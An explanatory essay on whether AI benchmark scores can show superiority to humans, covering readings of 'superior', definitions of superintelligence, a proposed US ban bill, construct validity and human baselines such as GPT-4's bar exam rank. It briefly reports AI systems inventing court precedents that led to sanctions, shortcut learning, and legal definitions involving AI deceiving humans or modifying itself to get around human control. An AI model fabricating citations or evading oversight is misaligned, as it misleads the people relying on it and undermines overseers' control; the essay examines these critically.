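# Can benchmark scores show that an AI system is superior to humans across domains?

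## What the claim of superiority says and what it rests on

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. AI systems have overtaken people on many benchmarks, including ones for image recognition, reading comprehension, programming and competition mathematics. By late 2026, some of the people who build these systems had concluded that AI equals or surpasses humans in general, not only on the tests. Critics can accept every score and still dispute that conclusion. Part of the disagreement is about evidence. But people also use "superior to humans" for at least six different claims, some of which are true even of a pocket calculator, and much of the disagreement comes from that ambiguity.

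The best-known recent case came from OpenAI, which released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can learn and reason about as broadly as a person. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra fits the definition. Other remarks from the launch were more cautious. Gizmodo quoted Brockman as saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* noted the admission that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing". Joshua Achiam, long a safety researcher at OpenAI, has gone further, saying that superhuman intelligence is here.

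Brockman and Achiam made different claims. AGI usually means a machine as general as a person, while "superhuman" means one that is better than people. OpenAI's 2018 charter blurs this distinction by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman's remark leaves the verdict to users and doesn't make clear which definition he had in mind.

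### Benchmarks, domains and baselines

A test of one hundred multiplications of three-digit numbers, with one point for each right answer, is a benchmark, and the number of points is a score. If forty office workers take the test with pencil and paper, have an hour for it, and average 82, that average is a human baseline, the score that a stated group of people obtained under stated conditions. The baseline would change if the workers had ten minutes instead, or if forty accountants took the test. A pocket calculator would score 100 if someone pressed the keys.

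The domain here is arithmetic. A domain is a family of tasks that people treat as one area of ability, and a benchmark tests only a sample of those tasks. This sample is narrow, with no fractions and no word problems, which the calculator can't solve until somebody turns them into calculations. The test also sets a criterion for doing better, which here is accuracy. If the examiner had asked for the working as well as the answer, the office workers would have won easily.

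ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a real benchmark with the same parts. It drops a system into small unfamiliar games without explaining the rules. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra scored 99.9% with a "souped-up harness". A harness is the set of tools around the model that help it through the task. With the benchmark's standard harness, Astra scored 66%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30%. The human baseline is based partly on how few actions a player needs. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said, in a statement OpenAI put on its launch page, that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels, and he called this human level on the test for practical purposes.

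A month after the launch, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers and benchmark creators attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, meaning that people had tuned the model's instructions until the score went up. Outside evaluators also complained of opaque testing. The objection has some force, since Astra scored 99.9% with a special harness but 66% with the standard one. But 66% is still more than twice Opus 5's score and over eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the special harness can't explain a gain made without it. So Astra probably did get much better at unfamiliar games. Whether it got better at unfamiliar things in general, as a claim of AGI requires, is a further question.

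### Six readings of "superior to humans"

To keep the readings apart, let a_d be the AI system's level in domain d and h_d the human level in the same domain, on the same criterion. Let w_d be the domain's weight, which is its share of a combined score. Weights are never negative and add up to 1. The value of h_d depends on whether the comparison is with average adults, trained professionals or the best person alive, but any fixed choice will do for now.

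The table applies each reading to two machines that nobody calls generally intelligent, a chess engine and a pocket calculator.

| Reading | Condition | Chess engine | Pocket calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior on one task | a_t > h_t for a single task t | Yes: winning a game of chess | Yes: multiplying two numbers |
| Superior in one domain | a_d > h_d for one named domain d | Yes: chess | Arguable: yes for calculation, no for arithmetic with word problems |
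| Superior in every domain (dominance) | a_d > h_d for every domain d compared | No | No |
| Superior in nearly every domain | a_d > h_d for all but a small share of domains | No | No |
| Superior overall | Σ w_d·a_d > Σ w_d·h_d | Only if chess has an enormous weight | Only if calculation has an enormous weight |
| Able to learn to surpass people | For each d, a_d(T) > h_d after some feasible amount of training T | No, if it can only play chess | No |

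When overall superiority is judged by a weighted average, the result can depend on the weights. Suppose people score 50 in each of four domains (chess, calculation, reading and conversation) on an invented scale from 0 to 100, while a chess engine scores 100 in chess and 0 in the others. With equal weights, the engine gets 25 and people get 50. If chess instead has weight w and the other three domains share the remaining 1 − w, the engine gets 100w and people still get 50, so the engine is "superior overall" once w exceeds one half. That weighting is unreasonable, but the formula allows it, so somebody has to choose the weights and defend them.

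Dominance is the only case in which nobody has to choose weights. If a_d is greater than h_d in every domain, then every difference a_d − h_d is positive, and so is their weighted sum, whatever the weights. Conversely, an AI system that comes out ahead under every possible set of weights must be ahead in each domain, because one permissible set puts all the weight on that domain. If people lead in even one domain, some set of weights puts them ahead overall, and the dispute is then about whether those weights are reasonable.

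A lead in nearly every domain is a much weaker result than dominance. Suppose an AI system scores 55 to humans' 50 in nine domains and 0 to their 50 in the tenth. It leads in 90% of domains but loses overall if the domains have equal weights, because its nine leads of 5 points add up to 45 and its one deficit is 50. Adding points this way assumes that a point means the same thing in every domain, which is a large assumption. Kamradt's 96% is a small real example of a lead almost everywhere, since even within one benchmark Astra was not more efficient than the human baseline on every level.

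The claim that a system can learn to surpass people differs in kind from the others, because it concerns what the system could become. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero illustrates the difference. One learning method, playing against itself, produced separate players of chess, shogi and Go, each of which beat a leading program at its own game but could not play the other two. The learning method was therefore superior across several domains, while each trained player was superior in only one. Someone who says that AI "can" outdo humans at anything may mean that today's system already does so, or that engineers could train one that would. A score from today's system is much better evidence for the first claim.

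### Definitions of superintelligence

The oldest well-known definition is also the most demanding. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". This definition adds two requirements to dominance. The machine must win by a large margin, and it must be compared with the best person at each activity, so it has to outdo the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels. A machine falls short if even one living person keeps pace with it in one activity.

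Good used the definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine could start an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. But the argument needs only a small part of the definition. A machine that surpassed people at designing machines would be enough to start the process, even if it were worse than people at other tasks, such as writing novels. So some of the consequences people fear or hope for from general superiority may require superiority in only one particular domain.

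Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to popularize the term "superintelligence", loosened Good's standard. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) still made the comparison with "the best human brains" and listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields that counted. The definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) omits both details and requires only a mind that far exceeds "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom adds that a chess program does not qualify, because it is clever only at chess.

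The meaning of that sentence depends mostly on two qualifiers. "Virtually all" makes it a claim about nearly every domain, with an unspecified number of exceptions. "Of interest" limits which domains count, and Bostrom leaves open whose interest he means. Suppose that a system surpasses every scientist and engineer but is bad at comforting the bereaved. Someone whose list consists of science, strategy and economics will call it a superintelligence, but a hospital chaplain might not, even if the two agree on every score.

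The qualifiers are still sensible. Without them, a machine that had cured every disease would fail to meet the definition if it couldn't do a passable impression of a particular person. But the definition can't be applied until someone has listed the domains and said how many exceptions are too many. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about timelines, avoids this problem by asking when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard also requires dominance, but it is measured by task and adds price as a second criterion.

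### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Under a bill introduced on 23 September 2026, the choice of reading could affect whether someone goes to prison. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas had announced the bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office presented it as a way to stop the building of "machines humans cannot control". The bill has two definitions of superintelligence and would ban any system that meets either one.

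The first definition compares machines with people. As Stan (2026) describes the bill text in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in "most domains or tasks". This is a weaker standard than superiority in nearly every domain, because anything over half counts as "most". The sponsors' earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, instead refers to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Press accounts of the introduced bill also vary. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes AI that exceeds human cognition "across domains", while Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*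 (2026) describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, without mentioning domains.

These differences in wording would change which systems qualify. A system that equals good professionals in most domains and surpasses them in only a few would meet the summary's "match or exceed" standard but fail a test that requires beating humans in most domains. It is also unclear how a "broad range" compares with "most", since twenty domains out of a hundred might be a broad range but are not most of them.

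Whether a system beats humans in "most" domains also depends on how people divide up the domains. Suppose one system combines a chess engine and a calculator. On a list of chess, calculation, reading and conversation, it wins two domains out of four, which is not most. If conversation is left off the list, it wins two out of three and meets the standard. Counting tasks makes the problem worse. The 900 three-digit numbers form 810,000 ordered pairs, so if each multiplication is a task, a calculator gets 810,000 wins from three-digit multiplication alone. No court would read the law that way, but it would have to choose some way to count, and the bill's phrase "domains or tasks" lets it use either unit.

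Under the bill, individuals could face up to twenty years in prison, and the sponsors' summary says companies would face "the corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution. Del Schlangen notes in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a hostile but specific reading of the text, that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. A developer would therefore want to know, before finishing a model, which domains count and which people the model will be compared with.

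Other parts of the bill don't require a comparison across domains. Its second definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which a machine could do while remaining worse than people at most things. The temporary pause on advanced AI, according to Stan, applies to systems that took 10^25 or more operations to train, a threshold that requires no human baseline. The bill would also make a system illegal if it had any one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, which is close to the one domain Good treated as sufficient. Roll Call lists others, such as deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

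Schlangen objects that the precursor clause would outlaw AI already in use, since the sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Given the sponsors' description, that seems right. For current systems, prosecutors might then never need to prove that a machine is superior to people in most domains, because proving a precursor trait would be enough.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have the government test for superintelligence, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would forbid it. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, the earlier bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, and can potentially modify itself to get around human control. A system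 must meet all three conditions, so one that outperformed people in every domain but needed a human to start each task would not qualify.

Cappelletti reports that the Sanders and Casar bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, so courts may never have to interpret it. The word "superintelligence" is also becoming less precise. In the week the bill appeared, President Trump said that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

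### From scores to general superiority

None of these definitions mentions a benchmark. To get from test results to any of the wider readings takes an argument, and in outline it has four premises:

1. A higher score on a benchmark shows a greater ability in that domain.
2. The human score on the benchmark fairly represents human ability.
3. Results from different domains combine into one verdict.
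4. The domains that people have tested stand for the ones they have not.

If AI systems outscore people across the tested domains and all four premises hold, then AI is superior to humans in general. Few people write the argument out like this, and most would probably hesitate over at least one step if they did.

A critic might deny that a higher score shows greater ability, because a system can score well from memorised answers or tuned prompts. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The human score might be unfair because the people tested were bored, untrained or without their usual tools. Results from different domains might not combine into an overall score, because there is no agreed way to weigh better mathematics against worse tact. The tested domains might also be a poor guide to the rest, because people mostly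 build tests where answers are easy to mark, and AI could be strongest in those domains. Defenders of the argument can reply that humans are not fully general either.

Without one of its premises, the argument fails, but its conclusion may still be true. The calculator would still multiply better than office workers even if the test had been a bad one. Some claims about AI and humans don't need all four premises. The claim that Astra scored 66% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness needs none of them, because it only reports a test result. Claiming that an AI system surpasses people in one domain requires the first two, plus some confidence that the tasks on the test resemble the rest of the domain.

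Dominance does not need the premise about combining scores, because no weighting can reverse it. But it needs the premise about untested domains in its strongest form, because a single untested domain in which people lead would refute it.

Overall superiority is less demanding about untested domains, because a lead in the tested domains can offset a deficit elsewhere. Let the tested domains carry a share W of the total weight, and let m be the AI system's weighted average lead in them, in points. Let u be its weighted average lead in the untested domains, which is negative if people are better there. The system is superior overall when W·m + (1 − W)·u > 0, or equivalently when u > −W·m/(1 − W). If the tested domains carry 60% of the weight and the system leads by 20 points in them, it can trail by nearly 30 points in the untested domains and still be superior overall. If they carry 30%, it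 can trail by only about 8.5 points. Nobody knows u, and W depends on a judgment about how much the untested domains matter, so two people who accept every published score can set W at 0.9 and 0.3.

The claim that AI can learn to surpass people requires a different kind of evidence, because a high score in a familiar domain reveals little about how fast a system would learn an unfamiliar one. ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt to measure that, though only in games. Kamradt's statement for the Astra launch praised how efficiently the model learned to handle new environments, as well as its success in them. That efficiency is better evidence for a claim about generality than the 99.9%.

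## When a higher score shows a greater ability

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to work out what psychologists should investigate before publishing a test. To find out whether a typing test picks good typists, a psychologist can give it to job applicants, measure their speed at work six months later and compute the correlation. Nobody can do this for anxiety or intelligence, because there is no separate measurement of either to compare the test with. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposes that the psychologist instead state what a theory of the unobservable thing, the construct, predicts, and then check whether the test results fit. For instance, people diagnosed with depression should score high on a test of negative emotions. Predictions that come true give a better reason to trust the test when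 they were unlikely.

A higher benchmark score shows a greater ability only if the tasks on the test are good evidence about the tasks that aren't on it. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) doubted that some of the best-known tests in AI show greater ability in this way. They compared these tests to a museum in a Sesame Street book, where Grover walks through rooms of assorted objects, opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. They complained that researchers treated a finite set of language tasks or labelled photographs as a measure of language understanding or vision in general. But being finite doesn't by itself make a test a poor measure, since every school exam is finite too.

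### Four kinds of evidence

Content evidence concerns whether the tasks cover the ability. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, is often used to measure mathematical reasoning, but it covers only part of that ability because it doesn't require proving theorems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives an example of a gap that is harder to spot. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore poor evidence of skill at calculating with awkward numbers.

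Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same ability. If GSM8K measures mathematical reasoning, it should rank AI models in roughly the same order as other tests of mathematical reasoning do.

Discriminant evidence, by contrast, shows that scores on tests of different abilities are not strongly correlated. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) discusses a question like those in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong? The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ therefore needs discriminant evidence that it isn't just a reasoning test.

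Predictive evidence links scores to later results outside the test, as with the typists. A benchmark of database queries would have such evidence if the models that scored higher later wrote more working queries for a company's analysts.

### How existing benchmarks hold up

Bean and colleagues checked how often the makers of benchmarks gather evidence like this. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522. From these, 29 experts picked out and read the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark measured, although nearly half of the definitions were contested, and 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline.

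On a test of 100 questions, a model that scores 82 and another that scores 80 may well be equally good, since luck alone moves each score by about 4 points. A benchmark without a human baseline can't support any claim of superiority to humans. The percentages above are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The papers also stop in 2024, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers haven't shown it.

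Desai and colleagues went further and tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety. They dropped four that barely separated the models and four whose results depended too much on answer format. For each pair of the remaining 48, they computed how well the two benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed, on a scale from +1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order).

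Capability tests with the same label agreed with each other, but safety tests with the same label often didn't. For labels such as bias and refusal, many correlations were near or below zero. Some capability tests with different labels agreed too closely, since reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with other reasoning tests.

A finer check on individual questions gave the same result. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted withheld answers in two ways, by assuming one ability behind both tests and by assuming a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a right answer above a wrong one. Assuming separate abilities improved the AUC by 0.011 for reasoning and knowledge, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning tests. The method can detect a difference where one exists, since the improvement was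 0.062 when the pair was refusal of harmful requests and needless refusal of harmless ones.

BBQ is a bias test, but its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. In a sample of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared label did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

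None of this proves that reasoning and knowledge are one ability in AI models. Among children aged five to fifteen, a vocabulary test and a running race would produce similar rankings, because older children do better at both. Model size could have the same effect as age, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of such a general factor.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, tries to separate a model's size from its ability. It uses the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Kearns first applied factor analysis, the standard way to look for abilities behind human test scores. This produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. That factor rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable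 numbers inside a model. Kearns instead proposed a three-layer "structured capabilities model", in which size affects several capabilities, each along its own S-shaped curve, and the capabilities determine the scores, with some measurement error.

Once the statistical model accounted for the size of the AI models, the dominant factor disappeared, leaving narrower capabilities such as counting and simple parsing, recognizing sarcasm and causes, and keeping track of many steps. This new model fitted the scores better than factor analysis did. When Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn, it also predicted the scores on most of them better than a rival method from computer science. So scores probably do carry information about abilities, but a test's name isn't enough to identify them. However, the evidence comes from one family of puzzles in one format, many of the 4,395 AI models are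 variants of the same few, and the data include no people.

### Whether a test measures the same thing in people and machines

Comparing people with machines also requires evidence that the test measures the same thing in both, which it may not do even if it works within each group. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance, and they need it when they compare, say, native and non-native speakers of English. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that nobody should interpret a model's score on a human test as a human-like trait until researchers have checked for measurement invariance.

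Let X be a score, ξ the ability behind it and g the group that the test-taker belongs to. The test is invariant if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level of ability y and every group g, where F is the distribution of scores. In words, test-takers of equal ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they come from. A simple version treats the score as X = α + λξ + ε. Here α is a head start, λ is how strongly ability moves the score, and ε is noise.

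Suppose that α is 0 and λ is 1 for people, so a person with an ability of 70 scores 70 on average. Suppose also that a machine has an α of 50 because it was trained on many similar questions, and a λ of 0.5 because its score depends less on ability. If its ability is 60, it scores 50 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 on average. It outscores the person by 10 points although its ability is 10 points lower. A score can also understate a machine's ability. If a machine finds the right answers but keeps writing them in the wrong format, its α is negative.

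AI systems and humans can get similar scores on personality tests for different reasons. On one common questionnaire, with answers from 1 to 5, human averages lie between 2.89 and 3.66. Some of its items are reversed, so agreeing with them lowers the score. If half are reversed, a system that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on one half and 2 on the other, for an average of 3, which is within the human range. Sühr and colleagues report this pattern in models trained to follow instructions.

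Checking for invariance is hard, however, because it takes a sample of test-takers from each group, and researchers don't agree on what the population of AI models is. A single company's newest model is a sample of one. Psychologists also often skip this kind of work on their own tests. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. Expecting this work from AI researchers therefore seems a little unfair, but if nobody knows what a test measures in people, a higher score is even weaker evidence that a machine has more of an ability.

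### What passing the bar exam shows

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass before they can practise. Researchers later disputed how it ranked against human candidates. Even if its rank were undisputed, it would still be unclear what the pass showed about its ability.

The exam mainly tests whether candidates know legal rules and can apply them to short invented cases. Practicing lawyers also have to remember what the client wanted, notice when a question needs a specialist, and avoid making up court decisions. Examiners can leave most of this out because people who have the tested skills usually have these others too. Law school graduates, for example, have had years of practice at looking things up and know that lawyers can be punished for inventing precedents.

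If 95% of the people who have the skills an exam tests also have certain untested skills, then a person's pass is good evidence of both. For AI models, the corresponding share is unknown, and exam results can't be used to estimate it because the exam doesn't test the second set of skills. A model might have all of the tested skills and none of the untested ones, and its score would still be an accurate measure of the tested skills.

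Sühr and colleagues connect this risk to a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated. The case doesn't show how often AI systems invent precedents, and later models may do it much less. But someone would have to check their citations to find out, because a better bar exam score wouldn't settle it.

Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* recounts an argument the roboticist Rodney Brooks has made for years: we can infer from one sophisticated performance that a person can do many other things, but we can't do the same with a machine. The argument also counts against sceptics who infer general incompetence from a silly mistake. A person who couldn't count the letters in a word would probably be a hopeless lawyer, but a model that can't might still draft a good contract. If abilities are grouped differently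 in machines than in people, both a pass and a silly mistake are weak evidence of how competent a model is in general.

### Shortcuts, leaked questions and underperformance

A system sometimes scores well without even having the skill that the test is meant to measure. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives examples in her 2024 essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, which takes its title from a *Nature* headline that she disputes. One system learned to identify malignant skin cancers in photographs partly by looking for a ruler, because rulers appeared less often in the photographs of harmless growths. Another did well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another by spotting keywords that happened to go with the right answers. Such shortcuts stop working when the cue is missing, as in a photograph of a cancer without a ruler.

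A model's training data may also have included the questions or close variants of them. Researchers can test for this by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer. Kearns cites several studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. If a model can add Sophie's apples but not Liam's, its original score overstated its ability at arithmetic. If its score holds up across many such changes, memorization of particular questions is a much less likely explanation.

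A low score can also understate a system's ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies an old distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it manages to show. Someone who garbles a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. Firestone argues that a machine's failure may likewise come from superficial constraints, and that a "species-fair" comparison must equalise those constraints before anyone concludes that the underlying abilities differ.

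Desai and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large study, for the models and benchmarks the two had in common. On four benchmarks where models had to write an answer in exactly the right form, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.25, compared with an average of 0.74 on the other ten. The models can't have lost an ability between the two studies. The correlation was probably low because HELM put worked examples in its prompts and Desai and colleagues did not. The figures are rough, since only three models overlapped.

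Human scores should get the same scrutiny as machine scores. Cameron Buckner, a philosopher, argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics often judge machines against an inflated picture of human competence. People also practise on past exams and guess answers from the wording of the options. A critic who lowers the machine's score for such tricks should lower the human score too, and nobody can say in advance which reduction will be larger.

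### Matching the claim to the evidence

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a test may support one claim but not another, and that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Suppose an AI system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. Salaudeen and colleagues think it reasonable to claim that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. They think it far less reasonable to claim that it has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking.

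They accept the textbook claim on the grounds that Olympiad problems often involve university techniques such as linear algebra. That seems doubtful, since the contest is limited to mathematics that school pupils can know. But the claim has the advantage that anyone with the textbook can check it. The claim about expert reasoning has no such test, and defending it would require combining several kinds of evidence.

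*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief based on the same work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reduces the method to three questions: what exactly does the company claim, what did it test, and do the two match? The brief applies them to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that companies have used to support claims about general reasoning. It calls the benchmark respected but objects to how companies interpret the scores.

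This approach allows many claims of superiority. "The system answers GPQA questions more accurately than the experts who took the test" can be sound even if "the system reasons better than scientists" is not. Narrow claims like the first don't by themselves establish broad superiority, however many benchmarks they cover.

### Why flawed benchmarks have still worked

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), accepts nearly all of the criticism of benchmarks but still defends them. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers reused public test sets for years and tuned their models to them, so according to textbook statistics the benchmarks should have failed.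 Yet they guided a decade of real progress in image recognition.

Rankings can carry over from one test to another even when scores don't, and an engineer choosing between two designs needs only the ranking. Koyejo describes the clearest case in *Compass and certificate*. On a fresh test set for ImageNet, the accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order hardly changed. Hardt adds that the main ImageNet-era designs also ranked the same when researchers trained them from scratch on a deliberately different collection of noisy web images.

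A benchmark can rank models correctly against each other but wrongly against people. Suppose that models A and B score 95 and 93 on an old test, and that people score 90. On a fresh test both models drop by 12 points, to 83 and 81, while people, who never trained on the old test, still score 90. Model A is still ahead of model B, so an engineer could have used the old test to choose between them. But both models have gone from above the human baseline to below it. Sühr and colleagues, who accept Hardt's defence for models, make the related objection that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and humans are not trained on that data.

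The objection is strongest where machine and human scores are close, because a fall of 12 points would reverse a lead of 5 but not a lead of 30. Hardt warns that even rankings of models have become less reliable now that models train on much of the internet, because a worse model may have "crammed better for the test". He recommends giving every model the same task-specific training before the test. Similarly, people could practise on sample questions first. That would make the preparation fairer, but it wouldn't show that the test measures the same ability in people and models.

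### Output that needs no theory

Someone who just wants invoices translated may not care what ability produced the translations, as long as they are right. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) give this view some support in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They say that estimating how a model will do on more data of the same kind takes little measurement theory. The test items must be a random sample of that data, the model must not have trained on them, and there must be enough of them.

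A company could draw 500 of its invoices at random, have the AI system and its own translators each translate them, and check the results. If the system gets 490 right, its accuracy is 98%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. If the translators get 475 right, or 95%, the gap is probably too large to be luck. The company can then say that the system translates its invoices more accurately than its staff do, without deciding whether the system understands French. Similarly, a mathematical proof that a computer has checked is correct regardless of what produced it.

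This reply seems right for superiority on one task. It also avoids the problem with the bar exam, because the company tests the work it wants done instead of a skill that usually accompanies it. But the company has to be able to recognise a correct translation, and its estimate holds only while the invoices stay similar. A claim about translation in general would need a random sample of everything that people translate, from contracts to love letters, and nobody has a list to draw it from. The company could extend its result from invoices to love letters only by assuming that both depend on the same ability.

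## Which humans, and under what conditions

One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?* reports that non-specialists score about 35% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with subjects from chemistry to law, while experts score about 90% in their own fields. It also reports that an unreleased version of Meta's Llama 3 had reached 86%. That score is far above the non-specialists' and slightly below the experts', so whether the model did better than humans depends on which humans it is compared with.

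An AI system's score can be compared with the performance of at least five different humans or groups of humans. Suppose that a system proves 60 of 100 theorems taken from published papers. The median adult would probably prove none of them. A trained expert, such as a mathematics lecturer, might prove 50, the best living mathematician 75, and a team with a specialist in each branch 95. Humanity as a whole has proved all 100, since the proofs were already published. The system's score is therefore superhuman compared with the median adult and the lecturer, but lower than the other three. If the system then proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, it would have outdone humanity on that theorem but would still score below the team on the original 100.

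### GPT-4's rank on the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model's score on a simulated bar exam, 298 out of 400, was around the top 10% of test takers. The model scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the essays. But the body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain where its figure came from. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure closely matched results from the February sitting of the Illinois exam, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 repeat takers and 284 first-timers sat the exam.

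Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score fixed and compared it with other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois takers, February sitting | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois takers, July sitting | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers, estimated from national data | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed, also estimated | 45th | 69th | 15th |

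The 45th percentile follows from the 62nd. About 31% of first-time takers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and GPT-4 outscored 62% of first-time takers. Without the people who failed, it outscored 62 − 31 = 31 of the remaining 69 in every hundred, which is 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, which is the figure for a score of 300.)

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who made the first calculation reject the lower ranking. The two estimated rows assume that scores follow a bell curve, with a spread estimated partly from New York's pass rate. But whatever the shape of the curve, GPT-4 must rank lower among people who passed than among all first-time test-takers, because everyone who failed scored below GPT-4.

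OpenAI's figure was roughly right for people who took the test in February, but "test takers" suggests law graduates in general, and the July or first-timer figure represents them better. The right group for a comparison with new lawyers is the people who passed.

The test conditions changed the result about as much as the comparison group did. When Martínez reran the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare instruction to answer and 79.5% with worked examples and a carefully written prompt. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. The essay score is less reliable, because the lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays had no official marking scheme and didn't report any training as bar examiners. Human candidates also sit the exam without books, whereas GPT-4 had been trained on a huge amount of text, which Martínez compares to taking an open-book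 exam.

### Pay, practice and majority votes

The bar exam has thousands of motivated human candidates, but the makers of most benchmarks have to recruit people, and they often report little about how they did it. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues, which found small samples recruited for convenience, different test questions for people and models, and no estimates of uncertainty.

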